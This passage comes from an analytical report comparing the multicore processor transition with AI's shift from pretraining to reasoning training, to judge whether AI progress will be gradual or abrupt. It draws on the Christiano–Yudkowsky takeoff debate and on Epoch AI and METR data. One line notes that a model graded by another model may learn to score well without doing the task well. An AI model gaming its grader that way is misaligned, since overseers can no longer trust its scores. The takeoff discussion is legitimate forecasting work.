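In these equations, however, knowledge turns into computing power at the same rate whichever technology engineers are using, so the model assumes smooth handoffs between paradigms rather than deriving them. Suppose each paradigm multiplies performance by ten and then levels off. If a new one is ready every ten years, performance grows by an average of 26 percent a year. If one arrives ten years late, performance stands still for a decade. A chain of S-curves can therefore produce smooth growth or repeated stalls, depending on when each new paradigm arrives.

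Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and he thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would follow, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. He described Moore's law as doubling both the number of transistors and the speed of the circuits every 24 months, for a fourfold gain in computing power. The gain in speed depended on Dennard scaling and ended within about four years, but transistor counts kept rising. The first replacements were multicore processors and graphics chips, which used ordinary flat silicon.

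His claim about acceleration has held up poorly, since growth in computation per dollar slowed after 2005. His weaker claim, that new paradigms keep computing growing exponentially, has held up much better.

Some of Kurzweil's readers soon cited the processor case. In the discussion under *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, one commenter pointed out that new processors had lower clock speeds than the Pentium 4 but outperformed it by the factor Moore's law would predict. This overstated the improvement for a single core. The Pentium G850 of 2011 was about four times as fast as the Pentium 4 of early 2004 on Preshing's adjusted scores, while doubling every two years would have made it almost 13 times as fast. Another commenter brought up Amdahl's law and asked how far computing power can substitute for other things.

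### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual and abrupt progress

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces a separate argument, about AI itself, to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had, with each invention helping people make the next.

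In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) later made a different case for gradual change. He argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. On this view, before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the general abilities of a human, someone will build a slightly worse version, which would already change the world a great deal. He made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 to 4 percent that is normal now.

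Progress that is "gradual" in this sense can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years, with no sudden jump, to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), they disagree mainly about whether a small technical improvement can have a huge effect. Yudkowsky gave the example of a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the population falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical, and a builder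 might get from the first to the second within an hour.

Christiano replied that AI systems become more useful in small steps. In his view, whether there is a jump depends on whether someone builds the first version before or after it would be a very big deal, and he expected it to come somewhat before. He also described the point when AI's output catches up with human output. Because AI's output grows faster, the growth rate of their combined output rises fairly quickly around that point, but the combined output itself does not jump.

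Christiano allowed that, as an exception, a new technology that improves faster than the established one can produce a giant gain if people adopt it only once it is far ahead. But he bet that people would adopt it earlier, when it was still slightly worse than its predecessor.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano mentioned the end of Dennard scaling in this exchange, but they disagreed about chips. Yudkowsky said that Google's TPUs were a significant jump over graphics processors (GPUs), and that a similar jump could happen in one crucial application of AI while everything else progressed smoothly. Christiano thought that TPUs were basically the same as GPUs and probably a bit worse. Much of this difference depends on the date of the comparison, because the first TPU had a large lead over Google's GPUs in 2015, but Nvidia soon closed most of the gap.

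Yudkowsky agreed that chipmaking as a whole fits Christiano's picture, in which many companies invest huge sums in small improvements. But he called such progress "narrowly precedented" and thought most big moments in technology were different. He added that even in chipmaking, TSMC had an advantage over its competitors, as Intel had before it. In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same industry. He argued that the more people have searched a field for improvements, the more work it takes to do much better, and he considered this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as semiconductors and machine learning.

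The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI resembles chipmaking. Christiano's argument is weaker if the important discovery comes from an area few people are working on. He conceded that neglected technologies are easier to improve. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total investment in AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

### SemiAnalysis and the clock-speed comparison

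By late 2024 many journalists and analysts were reporting that larger pretraining runs no longer improved language models as much as expected. Developers had relied on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and training computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, rebutted these reports in December.

Patel and colleagues compared people who doubted that AI scaling would continue with computer enthusiasts in 2004 who watched clock speed and overlooked multicore chips. They argued that AI also had new ways to improve, including reasoning training, training data generated by models, and extra computation while a model answers. They expected the scaling laws for these methods to "stack", so that pretraining would become one of several sources of improvement and overall progress would continue, as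 Moore's law had.

They gave two kinds of support, one of which was spending. Amazon was preparing 400,000 of its own chips for the AI company Anthropic, at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion. This is evidence of what well-informed buyers believed, but Intel's plans for Tejas show that well-informed companies can be wrong. SemiAnalysis also sells research to people interested in the same industry.

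Their other argument was technical. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic finished training its large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but instead of releasing it, used it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly at little extra running cost. If this account is right, gains from pretraining can reach users through the newer methods even when the largest model is not released.

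The comparison with 2004 is right about clock speed, but it leaves out the programs that did not benefit. Computer enthusiasts who ran single-threaded games, for example, had good reason to be disappointed.

Stacking also doesn't guarantee steady total growth, because when one method slows, the others may not speed up enough to make up for it. Suppose pretraining improves some measure of AI performance by 30 percent a year and other methods improve it by 20 percent. If the gains multiply, the total grows by 56 percent a year (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56). If pretraining's gain then falls to 5 percent, the gain from other methods has to rise from 20 to about 49 percent to keep the total growing at 56 percent.

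### A model with one parameter

Christiano's remark about new competitors and the SemiAnalysis comparison both concern how well the successor performs when the old paradigm stops improving. In this report, r is the successor's performance at that point divided by the old paradigm's.

Let the old paradigm grow by 50 percent a year until it reaches 100, then stay there. The successor grows by 60 percent a year, and users always choose whichever is better. With r = 0.1, the successor stands at 10 when the old paradigm stops. It reaches 16 after one year, 26 after two, 41 after three, 66 after four and 105 after five. Users see no progress until it passes 100, so the length of the stall is:

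stall in years = ln(1/r) / ln(1.6)

If r is above 1, users instead get a sudden gain when they switch. Its size, in years of progress at the old rate, is:

jump in years = ln(r) / ln(1.5)

| r | What users see | Time to return to the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stall of 4.9 years | 36 years |
| 0.5 | Stall of 1.5 years | 11 years |
| 1 | No break | – |
| 3 | Jump worth 2.7 years | – |

The last column shows that a short stall can have a lasting effect. The successor grows only slightly faster than the old paradigm used to, so it takes decades to make up a tenfold deficit.

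The value of r depends largely on when people start work on the successor. Each year of delay divides r by 1.6, so starting about five years earlier would have raised r from 0.1 to 1. Christiano makes a similar point about how soon someone builds the first version.

If both paradigms had been improving at these rates all along, a successor with r = 3 would have overtaken the old one 17 years before the old one stopped improving, and users would have switched then, without any jump. For r to be well above 1 at the switch, the successor has to appear suddenly at a high level, or people have to ignore it for years. Christiano thinks both are rare in a large, competitive industry. Yudkowsky thinks major inventions often start as odd prototypes on the edge of a field, where they are easiest to ignore.

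The stall is smaller than the model predicts when people can use old and new technology together. If their outputs add, as in Christiano's x + y, the total with r = 0.1 grows by about 5 percent in the first year and faster after that. A successor with r = 1 causes no stall, but if it grows by only 20 percent a year, users fall further behind the old trend every year.

### Why the handoff was mild for parallel work

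Intel's first dual-core PC chip had two cores at 3.2 GHz, while the fastest single-core Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz. Judged by clock speed, the ratio of the dual-core chip's performance to the Pentium 4's, r, was up to 1.68 for perfectly parallel work, equal to about 1.3 years of improvement at 50 percent a year. For a program that used one core, r was 0.84.

Most programs fall between these extremes. By Amdahl's law, the dual-core chip breaks even when about 68 percent of a program's work is serial, so even a moderately parallel program could gain. But someone first had to rewrite the program to use both cores, and until then its effective r was still 0.84.

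One of the three advantages of parallel processing was that working successors already existed. IBM had been selling a dual-core server processor since 2001, and gamers had been buying graphics chips since the 1990s. If computing had depended on Kurzweil's nanotube circuits, which were still in laboratories, r might have been a thousandth. At 60 percent growth a year, progress would then have stalled for almost 15 years.

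The number of transistors on a chip also kept rising for both old and new designs. Chipmakers built multicore processors and graphics chips in the same kind of factories as single-core processors, so they did not have to wait for a new manufacturing industry.

Multicore chips also had ready buyers. Companies that ran servers had many separate requests to process, so they could use extra cores immediately. Intel priced its cheapest dual-core chip low enough that even PC owners without parallel software had little reason to avoid it.

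Sun's 32-thread Niagara chip ran a single-threaded program less than a quarter as fast as a conventional processor, so r was below 0.25. Adding cores could not raise r, because the program would not use them. For serial work, r therefore stayed below 1, and single programs did not get the successor's fast growth. They improved only through refinements of the old approach.

Even for parallel work, computation per dollar and per joule grew more slowly after Dennard scaling ended, though it did not stall.

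### One case, chosen in hindsight

Processors are a famous example of a handoff because the successors worked. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, apart from the supersonic jets that were briefly in service, but people rarely describe this as a failed handoff because no next paradigm took over. A collection of well-known handoffs will therefore overrepresent successes.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar objection, asking whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more machines. He also asked whether Lanier thought a calculating device from around 1901 offered better value than the devices of 2001. Nobody had claimed that, and the comparison shows only that computing improved enormously. Performance could rise through every paradigm and still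 stall for several years between two of them.

A better reply is to count other cases. In the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one participant listed 50 technologies and judged whether the history of each plausibly included a sudden advance. The participant marked 12 of them, or 24 percent, as having a "big" one, including aviation, nuclear weapons and aluminum production. These judgments were quick and not based on measured trends, and other commenters disputed several.

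The transistor is one of the disputed entries. The list names the MOSFET, the type of field-effect transistor that Dennard later scaled down, as a possible big jump. One critic noted that it was at first slower and less reliable than the bipolar transistor. Another pointed out that Nordhaus's data show almost no change in the growth of computation per dollar around 1959, the year the MOSFET was invented. In the model's terms, the MOSFET started out behind, but the bipolar transistor was still improving, so computing could keep advancing while the MOSFET caught up.

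Another commenter objected that 24 percent is the chance of a jump at any time in a technology's history, and that the chance of one at a particular moment, such as the arrival of AGI, should be much lower. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah started from about 5 percent and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from it.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, thought that such base rates were nearly useless here. He said that most stores don't sell books, but that this shouldn't worry someone already in a bookstore. In his view, the first AGI's power would depend on how general intelligence works, not on how the first steam engine or telescope performed. Shah replied that if sudden impacts are rare across many fields, there is probably some common reason, even if nobody knows what it is.

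Bensinger's objection is strong against using processors to estimate how often handoffs go well, since one case is little evidence of a rate. It is weaker against reasoning from the conditions that made this handoff mild, because we can check directly whether a new AI method already works, whether it uses the same chips, and whether customers want it.

### Algorithms that need no new hardware

A chipmaker needs years to design a processor and build a factory for it, and buyers replace their machines gradually. These delays spread out the gains from multicore chips. AI may not have the same delays, because a better algorithm can run on computers that companies already own.

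Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading professional Go player in 2016. He argued that it contained little innovation compared with earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He attributed it to the field's earlier neglect, since individual programmers had worked on Go before a large laboratory did. In a later discussion that included Cotra, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks would even be a noticeable jump on a graph of chess program quality over time.

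Software for ordinary processors gives some support to both. The 62,000-fold speedup by Leiserson and colleagues needed no new hardware, but it was possible largely because nobody had optimized the original program.

The objection weakens the comparison because a far better algorithm can reach users within months, and the slow replacement of hardware will not smooth out the jump. Christiano's argument makes such an algorithm less likely in a crowded field, but it doesn't rule one out. Processors also had nothing like Yudkowsky's reactor threshold, since doubling the cores normally gives at most twice the throughput.

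### A smooth line from a changed yardstick

From 2000 on, Kurzweil's projections count the simple calculations in a neural network instead of ordinary processor instructions, because he expected neural-network calculations to become the main kind of computing. He estimated that they were at least 100 times cheaper, which he considered equal to about six years of progress. At 50 percent a year, a hundredfold improvement takes more than 11 years.

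This affects whether his forecasts look accurate. He expected that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 20,000 trillion calculations a second. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU can reach that speed at its peak, but only with 4-bit numbers, and it costs far more than $1,000. With 32-bit numbers, it would fall much further short of his forecast.

Kurzweil had a reasonable case for measuring speed per dollar instead of counting transistors, because speed per dollar also reflects improvements in design, such as pipelining and caches. Changing the measure can also be right when people start using computers for different work. But someone could keep switching to whatever is growing fastest and present the combined trend line as steady progress. Continuing to report the old measure alongside the new one can help prevent this.

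The old measure is harder to identify for AI than for processors. When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of progress in one year with the next, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would measure. Christiano suggested tracking how much computation a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of resources. Yudkowsky agreed that these could be measured but doubted that they would be relevant to anything important. Christiano acknowledged that the hard part might be combining many tasks into a measure people care about.

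The same difficulty applies to the total that Patel and colleagues expect to keep growing, and they give no unit for it. They also recommend replacing tests on which models already score highly with harder ones. SPEC does this with processors, but researchers can link its old and new scores through machines tested on both suites. A comparable series for AI needs models tested on both the old and new tests, and someone still has to decide how much weight each test gets.

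## 2024–2026: AI's own shift from pretraining to reasoning training

The comparison with processors holds only if pretraining reached a limit, as clock speed did, and reasoning training then took over. Headlines in late 2024 supported the idea that pretraining had reached a limit, but later evidence mostly does not.

### Reports that pretraining had slowed

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late-2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a shortage of good text that developers had not already used. Google and OpenAI had tried pretraining on synthetic (model-generated) data, with disappointing results. Anonymous OpenAI employees said that synthetic data had made Orion, the company's next large model, too similar to earlier ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw no evidence that progress was leveling off but said it could at any time.

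OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found it disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

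Pretraining has always had diminishing returns. Under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly similar improvement, so every step requires ten times as much compute as the last. But the reports implied that a tenfold increase now brought a smaller improvement than it used to.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, checked this with eight Llama 3 models from Meta. Meta released them within eight months, so they probably differ mainly in size and pretraining compute. Their benchmark scores suggest how much a model should gain from ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat that prediction. The test is somewhat generous, because OpenAI's methods had also improved in the two years since GPT-4.

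The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a similar result. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data Epoch AI collected in September 2026, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about two points above the trend line for models without reasoning training. But o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released two months before GPT-4.5, scores 142.7. People who had used o1 had good reason to be disappointed by GPT-4.5, even though it was a normal improvement on GPT-4.

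Better methods can also outweigh a large difference in compute. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that Kimi K2, a Chinese model without reasoning training, used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Kimi K2 scored 140.6 in July 2025. The estimate is an outsider's guess, but even if it overstates the gap tenfold, Kimi K2 was the better model despite using less compute.

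In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, said publicly that no slowdown was in sight and credited Gemini 3's gains to improvements in both pretraining and post-training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points higher than the June version of its predecessor. That gain took five and a half months, compared with about six at the recent rate of progress. The score is consistent with his claim, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

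By 2026 OpenAI was making its final training runs larger again. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI scored Astra at 167, close to its trend line's value of 165.3 for that date. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum discussion, estimates that pretraining 2026's largest models took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly four times a common estimate for GPT-4.5.

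### Too few chips and a cheaper alternative

If pretraining still worked, there must be another reason developers held back in 2025. Transformer gives two, the first of which is a shortage of chips. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Training a GPT-5 that continued the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, and OpenAI would probably have needed around half its GPUs for three months to do it. It also needed those GPUs to serve customers and run experiments.

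The second reason is that reasoning training was cheaper. In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made tripling the post-training at least as useful as tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. It calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data.

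OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of carefully prepared data, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that such runs took about 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The company's projected spending for 2025 was about $9 billion, so its research used more compute even as the run behind its main product shrank.

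The slowdown in pretraining differs from the end of Dennard scaling because OpenAI could resume larger runs once it had more chips, while Intel could not have restored the old rate of voltage cuts by spending more. The evidence better fits a pause in scaling up pretraining than an end to its benefits. But developers rarely publish scores for models before post-training, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tenfold increase in pretraining compute improved models as much in 2026 as it did in 2023.

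### The size of the jump

OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. The ECI record, last broken 84 days earlier, rose that day from 130.0 to 136.6. The number of years of progress this equals depends on the earlier trend, and the table shows four ways of calculating that trend from Epoch AI's scores. The size of each jump is calculated using AI Impacts' method for linear trends.

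| Trend used as the baseline | Points per year | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Record, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Line through all records without reasoning training | 6.4 | 10 months |
| Records without reasoning training, February 2024 to February 2025 | 11.2 | 4 months |
| Line through reasoning-model records | 14.2 | 3 months |

The two-year figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead when it came out in March 2023. The record then barely moved for a year. Measuring from GPT-4 therefore gives a slow trend, and almost any new model looks like a jump against it. The scores are also uncertain by several points. Using o1-preview's score of 135.8 instead of o1-mini's lowers the first figure to 1.7 years.

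None of these jumps comes near ten years of progress, but that standard is hard to apply to such a young field. At 6.4 points a year, ten years of progress would be 64 points, almost as large as the gap in early 2023 between GPT-4 and one of the weakest small models in Epoch AI's table.

The change in growth rate matters more than the initial step. If the line for models without reasoning training had continued at its old slope, it would have reached about 144 by June 2026. The line for reasoning models had reached 162 by then. The initial step accounts for just under 5 points of the 18-point difference, and faster growth accounts for the rest.

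However, part of the acceleration came before o1. The third row of the table shows that models without reasoning training were already improving by about 11 points a year from early 2024, although starting at the end of the flat year raises this figure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the record rose from about 8 to 15 points a year.

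However, Epoch AI's method would make that date too early if scores jumped in September 2024, when o1-preview was released. The method fits two straight lines that have to meet, which cannot reproduce a sudden jump, so the steeper line would have to start before it. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. That is too wide to identify a cause, yet it still ends just before o1-preview's release.

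Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including some that allowed a sudden change in trend, to the early part of each of four measures of AI capability. It tested how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added data and repeated the test. Separate lines for models with and without reasoning training predicted best on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's task horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and developers also began using more test-time compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the fit cannot show which change caused the faster progress.

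### Task horizons and ARC-AGI

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly in software.

This measure did not jump with o1-preview. In an older version of METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 18.7 minutes in June 2024. Growth at the same rate would have reached about 23 minutes by September, when o1-preview was released. The estimate for o1-preview was 22 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 12 to 41. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes without reasoning training.

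According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones between the two periods, so part of the difference may come from the change in tasks. The newest horizons are also the least certain because METR has few tasks long enough to measure them, and it considers values above 16 hours less reliable.

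Scores on a single test can rise far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles that require a model to infer a rule from a few colored grids. The best published score rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 84.6 percent in February 2026. Over the same nine months, the ECI record rose from 147.1 to 156.2, slightly slower than its average rate. Scores on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, rose even faster. The best model scored about half a percent in March 2026, and in September OpenAI reported 99 percent for Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the test, got 62.7 percent using its standard setup for comparing models.

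### Whether the index hides jumps

A steady index and a sudden change on one test can both describe the same progress. Indexes of this kind assume that a model's chance of answering a question depends on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose ability rises at a constant rate and every question on a test is equally hard. If a model's score rises from 3 to 85 percent in nine months, its scores at equal intervals are about 3, 10, 29, 60 and 85 percent. Most of the rise comes within a few months, even though ability improves at a steady rate. This may explain much of what happened on ARC-AGI-2, where early scores were so low that they could hardly show progress.

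The index also averages across areas, so if ability in one area out of 20 rises by five units and the others stay the same, a simple average rises by only a quarter of a unit. SPEC scores work the same way, which is why an 18-fold gain on libquantum raised the total by only 27 percent. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that a higher score requires progress on several benchmarks that are difficult for other models. The ECI can therefore hide a jump in one kind of work, though it would show a jump in most kinds at once.

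The ECI's points depend on the choice of benchmarks and the assumed shape of the curve, so growth of 14 points a year instead of 6 does not mean that models' usefulness grew more than twice as fast. The ECI and METR's horizons also both rely heavily on programming, so their acceleration at about the same time is weaker confirmation than two independent measures would give.

### The conditions for a mild handoff

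The move to parallel processors went smoothly where a successor already worked, used the same factories and had buyers waiting. AI met the first condition more fully than processors did. The first reasoning models set a new ECI record on the day they were released, while the older kind of model was still improving. In the one-parameter model, r was slightly above 1 on this index, compared with 0.84 for Intel's first dual-core chip running a single-threaded program.

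But reasoning training starts from a pretrained model and improves it, rather than replacing pretraining. Pretraining is more like transistors, which kept shrinking and supplied both single-core and multicore designs. A better pretrained model can make reasoning training more effective, which supports the argument by Patel and colleagues that the gains stack.

Both methods also draw on the same growing supply of compute. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. A developer can use the same GPUs for pretraining one month and reinforcement learning the next, so the shift to reinforcement learning didn't require building a new industry first. But the two methods compete for those GPUs. Serving reasoning models to customers also takes more chips, and the developer pays for that compute with every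 answer.

The third condition, ready demand, was easy to meet. Programmers had to rewrite software before it could use a second core, but someone who types a question into a chatbot can use a reasoning model at once. AI developers have to do the preparation instead, by building many tasks whose answers can be graded reliably. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes rapid growth in revenue and funding at OpenAI and Anthropic, which let both companies add compute faster than the world as a whole.

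### Checkable answers and parallel work

Just as multicore chips mainly helped programs that could divide their work, reasoning training mainly helps with work whose answers a computer can check, such as a proof or a program that has to pass tests. This is because the training works by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

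Its fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. A computer grades these results too, so they are not evidence that AI is progressing more slowly on work that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models to work under these restrictions. It also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change.

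Researchers prefer benchmarks that a computer can grade, so they have few long records of how well models do work such as giving advice or writing essays. SPEC measured the speed of single programs throughout the handoff in processors, so anyone could see that speed fall behind. Nobody has an equally good record of the work that reasoning training might leave out.

The analogy also fails in ways that favor AI. Amdahl's law strictly limits how much extra cores can speed up a program, but developers can make some answers easier to check. They can write detailed grading guides or use one model to judge another's work, though the model being judged may then learn to score well without doing the task well. Skills can also transfer between subjects. A model that learns to check its steps in mathematics may do the same in a legal argument, whereas a second core does not speed up a single-threaded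 program.

Finally, programming has checkable answers and makes up a large part of AI research. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but faster chips did little of the engineers' own work. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. According to the website Globaia, a second-hand source, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

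This feedback cannot have caused the acceleration of 2024. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that scores began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. By Amdahl's reasoning, the work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the effect. If AI makes half of all research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up 1.8-fold (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)).

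### How far reasoning training can scale

Developers could increase reasoning training quickly because they started from so little. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase only about doubles total training compute, but another hundredfold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the first hundredfold increase takes eight months. In its notes on individual models, Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning compute at about 10 percent of pretraining compute for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and between 10 and 100 percent for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025).

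The philosopher Toby Ord made the same argument in October 2025 with larger numbers. He estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling total training costs, and that another million-fold increase would multiply those costs by about a million. He also argued that models learn little from each unit of compute spent on reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every word or piece of a word, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before it learns whether its final answer was right.

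Several forecasts of a slowdown follow from this. *Improvements in 'reasoning' AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* (Wiggers, May 2025) reported that Epoch AI thought progress from reasoning models could slow within a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that post-training compute probably could not keep growing for much more than another year.

The ECI shows no slowdown yet. The record rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The forecasts about reasoning training could still be right, because its growth may have slowed while larger pretraining runs and better methods made up the difference, as stacking would predict. Popst raises the possibility that the acceleration is temporary, because it comes from methods that are expensive to scale and started from a very low base.

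The best public experiment on the limits is by Khatri and colleagues (2025), who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. They found that a model's success rate on mathematics problems followed an S-curve:

gain = largest possible gain / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute used, M is the amount that produces half the largest possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model gets half the gain at M, 91 percent of it at ten times M, and 99 percent at a hundred times M. Different training methods had different ceilings, though some changes only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. A larger pretrained model had a higher ceiling. Reasoning training therefore follows the growth curve of a paradigm with its own ceiling, but better methods and more pretraining can raise that ceiling. Some of the flattening also comes from the measure, because a success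 rate can't exceed 100 percent.

Nesov raises a different doubt, that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already has. In a study he describes, models tried each problem many times and succeeded if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them within 8 to 400 attempts, depending on the test. A pretrained model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 200. Reinforcement learning might raise the 2 percent success rate to 80 percent without enabling the model to solve any new problems.

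That would still be a large improvement for users, who usually want a right answer on the first attempt. But it would mean that pretraining limits what reasoning training can achieve. The study used little training by 2026 standards. OpenAI says that Astra has since helped solve long-open mathematical problems. It seems unlikely that a 2024 model would have done this through repeated attempts, but Astra also had more pretraining, so the result does not show whether the ability came from pretraining or reasoning training.

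### Money and text after 2028

Nesov's main forecast is about compute. The cost of the largest training system was rising about 2.35-fold a year, which would bring it to $140 billion in 2028 and about $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone will pay the second sum unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without rising budgets, compute would grow only as fast as computation per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. In his estimate, training compute grows 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold takes

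ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

He also expects text to run out. A model trained on the $140 billion system could use about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers had disclosed datasets of up to about 40 trillion, and models gain less and less from repeating the same text more than about five times. Developers could turn to video, but it is uncertain how much a language model would learn from it.

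Commenters on the post thought he overstated the slowdown. One expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year, because factories would keep producing more chips even if budgets stopped rising. Another thought progress would lag compute by two or three years, so a slowdown in 2029 would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032. Epoch AI points to an earlier constraint. Training runs may stop getting longer after 2027, and their increasing length has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

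The forecast resembles what happened to the TOP500, where spending hid the slower improvement of chips for several years, but the forecast depends on a guess about investors. Epoch AI reports that yearly spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, and that the leading companies still use less than half of the world's AI compute. They can grow for a while by taking a larger share, but after that their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

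### A further paradigm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that none of these trends will matter much in the end. He expects human-level AI to come from an undiscovered learning method closer to the brain's, rather than from language models. He thinks that once such a method does anything impressive, turning it into AI that far surpasses people would take very little further work, perhaps 30 person-years or less. He also expects the method to need much less compute than today's largest models.

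The shared supply of chips helped reasoning training spread without a stall in 2024, but if he is right, it would also let a new method start on hardware that companies had bought for language models. The new method would not have to wait for new factories or rewritten software.

Reasoning training is some evidence against this. It was a new source of gains that needed no new hardware, and in a crowded field its first version was worth between a few months and two years of progress. Byrnes could reasonably reply that it only extended language models, which thousands of researchers were already improving, so it is little evidence about a method that most of them are ignoring. The same small group could also work on its method for decades without success, and we couldn't tell in advance from the ECI or METR's horizons whether it would succeed.
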